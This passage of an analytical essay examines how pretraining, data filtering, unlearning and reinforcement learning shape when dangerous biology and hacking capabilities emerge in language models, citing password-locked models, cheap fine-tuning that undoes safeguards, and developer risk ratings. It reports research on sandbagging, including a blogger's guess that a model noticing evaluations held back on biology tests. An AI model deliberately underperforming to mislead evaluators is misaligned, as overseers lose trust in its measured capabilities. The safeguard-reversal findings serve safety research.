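The evidence for that is thin and comes from one small model and one random seed. The fine-tuned model mastered so few patterns at the usual standard of 80% correct that Park and colleagues lowered the standard to 50%. On five-number puzzles, the range of patterns it could produce followed the same order as under reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model also answered immediately, while the reinforcement-trained models learned to reason first, so the difference could come from the reasoning. The measure adds some doubt too. A model that writes 100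 balanced solutions and gets 60 right scores lower on it than one that writes only five right-heavy solutions and gets four right, although the first solved far more puzzles.

The order may also depend on which forms the starting model already tends to write. In a separate test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model, before reinforcement learning, wrote solutions of the left-heavy form (A − B) ÷ C + D about 11,000 times and of the right-heavy form A ÷ (B ÷ C + D) only 19 times. It rarely used either form where it was correct. That imbalance gives reinforcement learning many more chances to reward the left-heavy form, so the order could partly come from pretraining even though the starting model solved almost none of the four-number puzzles.

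The researchers found a similar preference in formal proofs, in which a computer checks every step. Some of these proofs split into two parts, and a right-heavy proof is one whose second part is longer. In the fine-tuning data for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, 35% of the two-part proofs were right-heavy. After reinforcement learning, 29% of the two-part proofs the model wrote for a sample of the same questions were right-heavy. The fine-tuned version from before that training was not available, so it is unknown how much of the change came from reinforcement learning.

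### Task, starting model or training method

Suppose a developer's last three models all crossed a threshold for cyberattacks before one for biological weapons. Whether the next model will do the same depends on what caused that order.

If the hacking tasks are simply easier, other developers' models should show the same order, and the order should stay the same when data and training change. Liu and colleagues found agreement across model families, which is evidence that such orders exist. But their tasks range in difficulty from copying a string to three-step arithmetic, and two dangerous capabilities with nearby thresholds could easily be among the one in five pairs that switch order.

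The order could also come from the starting models. A developer whose pretraining text contains a lot of code might see hacking skills appear first, while a competitor with more biology text might see biology skills first. In that case, the order could change from one model to the next if the developer adds a round of fine-tuning on another model's answers, as happened with the mathematics problems in Duan's comparison.

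Or hacking may come first because the developer relies on automatically checked rewards, which suit hacking exercises better than laboratory work. In that case, someone who obtained the weights and fine-tuned them on worked answers in biology could unlock the biology capability before hacking, much as Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model learned right-heavy solutions before balanced ones.

Comparing three successive models cannot distinguish these explanations if the developer used similar data and methods for all of them. None of the three research groups measured performance on a dangerous task or tracked the same skills from early pretraining through reinforcement learning. Tracking skills this way would show whether those that emerge late in pretraining are also the last to respond to elicitation.

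## Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

A model can fail a test of dangerous biology because its developer suppressed the knowledge after pretraining or because pretraining never supplied it. The two kinds of model can get the same score, so researchers tell them apart by fine-tuning each one and measuring how much training it takes before the capability appears. Fine-tuning on a single worked answer has sometimes brought back a suppressed capability. Teaching a language model missing knowledge has taken tens of millions of tokens of text on the subject, although the computing often costs less than $100.

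### Capabilities behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid a capability of known size in models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code.

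On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration for many passes was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. On the code explanations, fine-tuning never quite reached the score the model got with the password.

The recovery also spread beyond the demonstrated material. Examples from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and examples from one domain often unlocked another even when the researchers had locked each with its own password. A few examples of one subject should not improve a model's performance in another if it is learning both for the first time. The spread of the recovery, like its speed, therefore suggests that the capability was already there.

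Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model surpassed the weaker one but stayed below its own hidden level, however many examples it got. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions one can draw from Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities in Claude 3, because Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 and no demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanations. It did badly on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never solved the problems. The password still brought out the full capability, so it was in the network, but without the password the model sampled too few correct answers to learn from. A failed run of reinforcement learning is therefore poor evidence that a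 model lacks a capability.

These locks are artificial. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models specifically to perform well on the hidden tasks, which may have made those capabilities easier to bring out than naturally hidden ones. They partly tested this with very small models that learned the password rule from the start of training instead of through later fine-tuning. Those models took two to four times as much data to unlock, though the amount was still small.

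Later work on sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability, has extended the result to larger models and found alternatives to fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Its technique, grafting, matched fine-tuning, but the paper still describes fine-tuning as the most reliable method that changes a model's weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) likewise treats fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as a strong baseline.

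Unlearning, post-training meant to erase knowledge, often only hides it, much as a password does. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tend to recover the erased content after fine-tuning on harmless text that does not contain it. A model retrained from scratch without the content should not recover it that way, so fine-tuning on such text is another test of whether knowledge is hidden or missing.

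### Pretraining without the dangerous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models of the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training text. The stricter filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents, and the screening used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers measured the missing knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous information.

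The unfiltered model answered about half of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. But always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not appear to decline.

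O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning on unrelated text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material.

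This resistance is strong only by comparison. The 305 million tokens were about one part in 1,800 of the pretraining text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing for one such fine-tuning run at about $50, and the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100, for someone who already has suitable text and the skill to use it.

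O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand more steps would take an attacker little compute, but they think good text is the scarce resource. The harmless stand-in's makers reported spending over $200,000 on its text collections and test questions, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. So the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models is small in compute but could be large in expert labour. Nobody has measured how much capability an attacker restores for a given effort spent collecting such text.

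The filtered models could also be exploited without any training, because they could still read and apply information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well on them. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the passages, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passages.

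A model with a search tool may find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could look up the answer directly, so the model would add little. That is reasonable for a single fact, but a capable model could also combine many documents into a plan that the person could not have made alone. Because elicitation includes tools, it can narrow a gap in knowledge without changing the model's weights.

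### Suppressed and filtered models compared

Password-locked models and filtered models differ in size and task, so the amounts of fine-tuning they need to recover a capability are not directly comparable. Two studies compared models that differed only in how the developer had removed the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) fine-tuned an unlearned model and a strictly filtered one on the removed subject until each predicted text about it as well as an unfiltered model did. The unlearned model needed 13 million tokens and the filtered model needed 92 million, about seven times as many. A third model, whose developers had concentrated the knowledge in one part of the network and then deleted that part, needed as many tokens as the filtered one.

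The second study gave a smaller difference for the same kind of filter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical text out of the training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because models of that size are too weak to test on real ones. When they removed whole documents, their largest model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned model. When they removed individual tokens instead, it needed 13 times as many. Removing documents evidently left a good deal of medicine in the training text.

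The need for extensive fine-tuning to recover a capability also doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. *DETER* (2026) filtered the pretraining text and trained the models, during pretraining, to resist learning the subject. At every model size, this more than doubled the fine-tuning needed compared with filtering alone. The filtered text was the same in both cases, so the models needed more fine-tuning because they were harder to teach, not because they were missing more knowledge.

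A model that gains a capability after a little fine-tuning may have learned it quickly rather than had it hidden all along. Researchers can check this by fine-tuning a matched model that was never trained on the subject. If the first model gains the capability far sooner, or improves after fine-tuning on unrelated text, it probably already had the knowledge. If both models improve at the same rate, the amount of fine-tuning needed reflects how hard the subject is to learn.

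### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. If a page on gardening includes a paragraph on medicine, the filter must either remove the gardening text as well or let the medical paragraph through. Rathi and Radford cite an early example from GPT-2, which learned basic French from short French passages quoted in a few of its English training documents.

They therefore trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens wherever they appeared. In one method, the model could still read the marked tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder.

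Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a slowdown, by estimating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. An unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing used for the 1.8-billion-parameter model with placeholders, and about 1/30 of that used with document filtering. Compared with the unfiltered model, the filtered models scored slightly lower on biology and about the same on other subjects, but they scored near chance on two medical examinations.

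The filtered models' internal representations distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model's did, but they did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. This fits missing knowledge better than hidden knowledge, because a network that had learned medicine should represent such differences even if it could not express them.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. This may be because a larger unfiltered model learns more medicine, while a filtered one has little to learn it from. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a great deal from the few samples that get past the filter or from a few examples in the prompt. Adding even a small number of errors to a good classifier's labels made filtering much less effective, but a less accurate classifier could still work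 if it removed more text.

### Protein models of different sizes

Maiwald and colleagues studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in a chain. It can then estimate which mutations would damage a protein. The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

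The filtering hurt larger models more. The researchers compared the models' rankings of mutations in viral proteins with laboratory measurements. Filtering had no statistically significant effect at 150 million parameters or below, but it lowered the rank correlation by 0.07 at 650 million parameters and by 0.12 at 3 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and 99% as much on non-viral proteins.

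Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of data the filters had removed, and estimated the computing cost. The table gives the cost of matching an unfiltered model of the same size, using their conversion rate for models trained with the strictest filter.

| Parameters | Filling in viral sequences | Ranking viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
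| 150 million | about $1–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | about $14–15 | about $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | about $16–23 |

These costs leave out the work of finding and preparing the data, which for proteins is mostly public. The larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning, but they had so much more to catch up on that they needed more fine-tuning overall. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it fell. The protein models all trained on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which may explain part of the difference. Each protein model was trained only once, so the exact trend is uncertain.

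The study includes a rare direct test of whether ordinary post-training closes a gap that pretraining created. The researchers further trained the filtered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models on the same measurements of non-viral proteins, then tested both on viral ones. Both improved, but the gap in rank correlation shrank only from about 0.12 to 0.09. When the training also included viral measurements, the filtered model was still 0.06 behind. A filtered model that had first recovered through training on the missing sequences matched the unfiltered model.

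### Genome models that recovered quickly

Work on Evo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model of DNA, suggests the opposite. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, among others, out of its training data. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that fine-tuning the model on related viruses, for less than an hour on one graphics processor, restored its ability to predict the excluded kind. Even before fine-tuning, they could use signals inside the network to predict the effects of viral mutations about as well as a protein model trained without filtering.

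Neither result shows that the model would be useful to an attacker. The correlation with measured mutation effects was only about 0.2, which Wei and colleagues call far too low for reliable misuse. The comparison model also differed in type and size. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* studied the same kind of recovery in Evo 2. Maiwald and colleagues note that fine-tuning improved some of the model's abilities, but that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. Without that comparison, researchers can't say how much ability filtering removed or how much fine-tuning restored.

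The models probably recovered quickly because the training data closely resembled what was missing. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, the study behind Wei and colleagues' article, found rapid recovery when, for example, models had to generalise between species of the same genus. Such species share much of their sequence, so learning one teaches a model a lot about the other. Maiwald and colleagues looked at more distantly related viruses. When they filtered out only some virus families, the models remained about as good on the others, and the researchers conclude that a model needs data from a family to become good at it.

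In the protein models, filtering hurt predictions of how well a virus would function after a mutation more than predictions of whether its protein would stay stable. Stability depends heavily on physical rules that apply to all proteins, so a model can learn much of it from non-viral ones. Some of the signals inside Evo 2 could likewise come from general biology rather than from viruses.

The same reasoning applies to text. A model trained without any text on one hospital drug may infer much about it from similar drugs, but not the date of a particular trial. The effect of filtering lasts longest when the missing material is specific and not closely related to anything that remains. Anyone deciding what to filter therefore has to consider related subjects too, and filtering those removes more useful knowledge.

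### Why filtering is strong evidence, and for what

These experiments are the strongest support for the reweighting view on capability gaps. In the earlier comparisons with mathematics, it was hard to tell whether a gap had really narrowed or only appeared to because of the scale. Here, researchers removed one subject from the pretraining text and left general ability almost unchanged. The resulting gap remained after unrelated fine-tuning, and in the protein models it mostly remained after training on neighbouring tasks. It also grew with model size. A developer can therefore use pretraining to make one capability lag behind the others, which comes close to setting the order.

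Training closes the gap if it teaches the model what it lacks, but not if it only brings out what the model already has. A developer's ordinary post-training mostly brings out existing knowledge, because it doesn't contain the missing text. Someone who has the weights and the text can train the model on that text. This is Qu's acquisition-limited regime, but for a whole subject instead of one invented operation.

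None of these studies used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to try to recover the missing knowledge, so they don't directly test the expansion view. But there is good reason to expect that method to fail on bare facts. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit telephone number that appears nowhere in the training text. A model that guesses has one chance in ten billion of being right, so it would almost never earn a reward. If the task instead requires the product of two large numbers that the model has never seen multiplied, it can work out the answer using methods it learned elsewhere, and reinforcement learning can make it use them more reliably.

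Most reasoning and planning is more like the multiplication. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a few documents. They contrast it with tendencies such as toxicity, where other researchers found that models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to manipulate. A model needs no particular facts to be toxic, and it needs few to plan a long task. It can learn to plan from project reports, software manuals, chess commentary and its own practice, and no filter could remove all of these and leave a useful model.

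Rathi and Radford see a related limit in their method. Their classifier marks tokens that contain medical knowledge, but other tokens that look harmless may improve a capability most. The tests in these studies also measured mainly knowledge, using multiple-choice questions, the prediction of text or sequences, and the ranking of mutations. None required a filtered model to carry out a long task.

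Making a biological weapon depends partly on specific facts, which filtering the pretraining data may keep a model from learning, at least until someone supplies the documents. Cyberattack depends much more on programming, which a developer could not filter out without losing an ability that customers pay for. A filtered model may therefore start out much better at cyberattack than at helping make biological weapons, and reinforcement learning on ordinary software tasks could widen the gap, because it adds none of the missing biology.

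## Tests of dangerous capabilities in released models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills. Developers also test their largest models for dangerous capabilities before release, but pretraining and post-training usually both change between releases, so the results rarely separate their effects. In 2025 OpenAI came closer to a direct test by giving one nearly finished model more reinforcement learning in biology and in hacking, then measuring how much each capability changed. Biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web, while hacking scores hardly changed.

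### One model trained in two dangerous domains

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI was preparing to publish. Testing only the version meant for release would not have shown what an attacker could turn it into, so the researchers trained it further as an attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They assumed a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

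For biology, the researchers trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to use a web browser while working on biology tasks. The clearest change was on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored 0% because it refused to answer, but after the extra training the model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. It remained below the expert baseline of 54% at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though part of the training targeted that skill.

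The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High level of risk. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical know-how and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. On OpenAI's tests, it usually scored the same as other open models or slightly higher. Wallace and colleagues did not give those other models the same extra training, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could get from them.

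For hacking, the testers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model's score on those rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The testers also used five simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps. All the models, including o3, scored 0% on these unless the testers gave them hints.

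Removing refusals and browsing the web, which helped most in biology, helped little with hacking. The original model never refused a hacking exercise. It could browse, but even after training it did not try to in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that hacking practice added little, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on general tool use.

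Hacking exercises have graded steps that a program can check, which should have made hacking the easier domain to improve. The result suggests that such steps help less when the model is weak at something the exercises teach poorly, such as managing its time. It fits the reweighting view slightly better than the expansion view, since additional reinforcement learning brought out little more capability. But 264 exercises is a small training set, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more varied data and better tools might have produced larger gains.

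The biology result is weak evidence for either view. Removing a model's refusals reveals what it could already do, and a browser lets it look up facts during the test. Neither requires the model to learn a new strategy. Wallace and colleagues suggest that further pretraining, for instance on the documents they had filtered out, might add more than reinforcement learning did, because many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge. However, OpenAI's milder step of halving some of the biology text in gpt-oss's pretraining seems to have made little difference, since o4-mini, a model without that reduction, did about as well on biology.

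Biology was also the domain closer to OpenAI's High level at the time. As far as the two domains can be compared, then, the extra training kept their order and widened the gap. How much the gap widened depends on the baseline. The gain in biology looks large when measured against the release version, which refused, but smaller against a version changed only to remove its refusals, and much of that smaller gain came from browsing.

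An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's pass@k on the professional exercises:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate of a single attempt and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, this is the usual formula for independent attempts. If α were 0.5, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones, because the model would keep repeating its mistakes. The fitted curve reaches 75% after an estimated 367 attempts. A well-funded attacker could make that many on a private copy of some software, but so many failures would be a deterrent against attacking a live system unseen.

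The formula assumes that the model eventually solves every exercise, since the curve approaches 100% for any p above zero. If more than a quarter of the exercises were outside the model's effective support, it could not reach 75% in any feasible number of attempts. The estimate is therefore a forecast that depends on which exercises the model can solve at all, which is disputed.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models but would not significantly advance the frontier, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues caution that if each release is judged only against existing models, a series of small improvements could make open models dangerous without any single release standing out.

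### The thresholds developers have declared

The other evidence is the record of when developers judged that their models had crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has a High and a Critical level in each domain. In biology, a model is High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. In cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers new ones.

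OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, and first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Among other things, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

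The next ratings came in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, Critical in cybersecurity, up from High for its predecessor. Twelve days later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Only Astra was rated High in AI self-improvement, the ability to help develop better AI systems.

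Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with biological weapons, according to its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 by April 2026. Later models stayed between CB-1 and the higher threshold, CB-2, but Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, called its placement of Mythos 5 below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

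| Date | Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stronger safeguards, as a precaution | | |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | | |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity | | High | |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 probably crossed | | |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | | Below Anthropic's threshold |
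| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | Critical | |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |

OpenAI's models reached the High level in biology about seven months before they reached it in cybersecurity. They reached Critical in cybersecurity another seven months later, but were still at High in biology 16 months after first reaching that level. If the levels were equally demanding in both domains, cybersecurity would have overtaken biology, which would count against the claim that pretraining fixes the order.

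The levels are not necessarily equivalent across domains, however. Helping a novice with a known pathogen and breaking into hardened software without supervision are different achievements, and there is no common scale for judging which is further from an ordinary chatbot's abilities. Levels are also hard to compare between companies. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI research if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic judged in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold because the model was not close to substituting for its research staff and would not dramatically speed up progress. A model could easily reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Anthropic's threshold.

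The thresholds have also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic used to describe CB-2 in terms of help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The revised wording requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that was close to the old threshold could be further from the new one.

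The dates partly reflect caution and the speed of testing. OpenAI "treated" ChatGPT agent and its first High model in cybersecurity as having reached the High level, a decision about safeguards that does not establish that either model had the capability. Biology ratings also depend more on experts' time than cybersecurity ratings do. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examined Anthropic's decision that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was below CB-2, and noted that the decision relied on evaluations that take a great deal of human work. The most recent automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Hacking tests are much quicker to score, so biology may appear to lag partly because its capabilities take longer to measure.

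Even with perfect ratings, the record could not show what caused the order, because each new model combined new pretraining with new post-training and the developers do not publish their pretraining data. When a model becomes better at hacking, the cause could be more code in the pretraining text, a larger network, more reinforcement learning on software, or better tools, so the record is consistent with either view.

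### The same weights with different scores

OpenAI held training constant in one release in the record. On 30 October 2026, it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that it offers only to approved organisations. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no additional training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The two differ mainly in which requests they answer and who may use them.

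On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra, another version of the same network, refused 29.2%. When the most common of 32 answers was scored and refusals counted as wrong, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%, a gap of 15 points, or 0.74 in log-odds. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives about 86% and 89%. This calculation is rough, because OpenAI may have counted refusals differently for the two figures, but it suggests that refusals explain the whole gap.

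OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to estimate how much capability safety training might be hiding. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability. Small differences in set-up also affect scores. OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on another biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% after finding that the model had been able to search the web and the comparison models had not.

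A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly would be harder to catch than one that refuses. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), suspects that this happened in biology, because OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did and its biology scores barely moved. This is a guess, and a real lack of progress would look the same. If a model did hold back only in biology, the gap between its biology and hacking abilities would look wider than it is.

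### How far each domain moved in one release

Dangerous capabilities changed unevenly from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports OpenAI's results from tests on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, in which the model succeeds if it gets the target to run code of its choosing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the biology results, from versions of the model with some or all safeguards removed.

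| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting recent browser flaws | 31.5% | 53.5% | +22 | +0.92 |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | about 58% | about 61% | about +3 | about +0.12 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | 72.8% | 69.8% | −3 | −0.15 |

Hacking scores changed far more than biology scores on both scales. SecureBio found small gains on some of its other biology tests and losses on others, and reported no distinct step up. The model already scored far above SecureBio's median human expert on every knowledge test.

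Other testers disagreed about both domains. According to thezvi, the research group Sequitur found large improvements in biology, and the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra in hacking. Irregular's tests had room to show an improvement, because no model solved the 15 hardest challenges. The tests therefore conflict on whether the gap between the two domains widened in this release.

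A test by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, shows a different problem, which is that models with the same success rate can differ greatly in speed. The institute spent five months building a simulated company network and asked models to obtain an administrator's encrypted password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to УНІАН's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the Guardian's. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time but took much longer, and earlier OpenAI models never succeeded. The institute had expected the network to withstand attack for months.

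By contrast, in 2025 gpt-oss and o3 could not get through much simpler networks without hints. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattack, and the network had no security staff watching for intruders, so the result does not mean that the public version could break into a real company unnoticed.

### Whether training on code widens the gaps

Neither the reweighting view nor the expansion view covers which capabilities developers will choose to train. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicts that developers will concentrate reinforcement learning on work that is profitable and quick to check, such as software engineering, or on speeding up AI research. Other abilities would lag behind, and models would become more specialised, with much wider differences between domains than pretraining on general text produced.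 The reader does not speak for Redwood and admits to being unsure.

The comment also casts doubt on the claim that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities latent in the base model, but its argument doesn't depend on this. Even if reinforcement learning only reweights existing abilities, it can widen a gap between domains when they receive unequal effort and transfer between them is limited.

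Which gaps between capabilities widen depends on how much training in one area improves the others. The browser and virology scores above are what one would expect if training on ordinary software improved hacking more than biology. But some biology work is programming. In one of SecureBio's tests, a model has to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers that describe them. GPT-6.2 Astra did well and in some cases beat the published results. Training on code could therefore widen the gap between hacking and laboratory know-how while narrowing the gap between hacking and computational biology.

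A developer can also widen a gap on purpose. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), thezvi writes that Opus 5 lags behind the Mythos models in offensive hacking and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training, although Opus 5 is substantially stronger than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, across the board. Size may also explain some of the lag, since thezvi treats the Mythos models as bigger.

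The main reply is that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach a model, so the strength of the base model still limits how far this training can take it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of reinforcement learning than per hour of pretraining. On a long task, for example, a model may work for hours and receive only a single right-or-wrong score.

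*How Well Does RL Scale?* uses OpenAI's published charts for o1, its first reasoning model, to estimate how much computing reinforcement learning needs to improve a model's performance. Raising that computing a hundredfold took o1's score on a mathematics test from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, each tenfold increase in computing roughly doubles the odds of success, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much.

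If that rule held elsewhere, it would give a rough estimate of the gaps that unequal effort can open. Suppose hacking and biology both start at 33%, and a developer spends 100 times more on hacking. Hacking would rise to 66% while biology stayed at 33%. But a capability whose odds started 1,000 times lower than another's would need about ten extra tenfold increases in spending to catch up, which no developer could afford. As with the reweighting formula, uneven training could reorder only capabilities that start close together.

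The rule comes from one mathematics test and one company's models, and it averages over problems of very different difficulty. It does not fit the sudden jumps in Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiments. Even a little information per hour can improve a model greatly, because a few bits can be enough to identify which of its existing methods works.

In a comment on his post *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) pointed to evidence, "or at least rumors", that pretraining was still yielding substantial returns. He gave Claude Opus 4 as an example of a model that seemed to have a new pretrained base. He also noted that Sonnet 4, presumably smaller, did about as well on some benchmarks.

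OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models show a similar pattern. Sol, the lighter one, exploited browser flaws in 50.5% of attempts and Astra in 53.5%, but only Astra reached High in AI self-improvement. That would make sense if heavy training on checkable tasks can nearly close the gap between a smaller and a larger model in a narrow skill, while broad research work depends more on what the larger model learned in pretraining. OpenAI has not released the two base models, so outsiders cannot check whether the difference existed before post-training.
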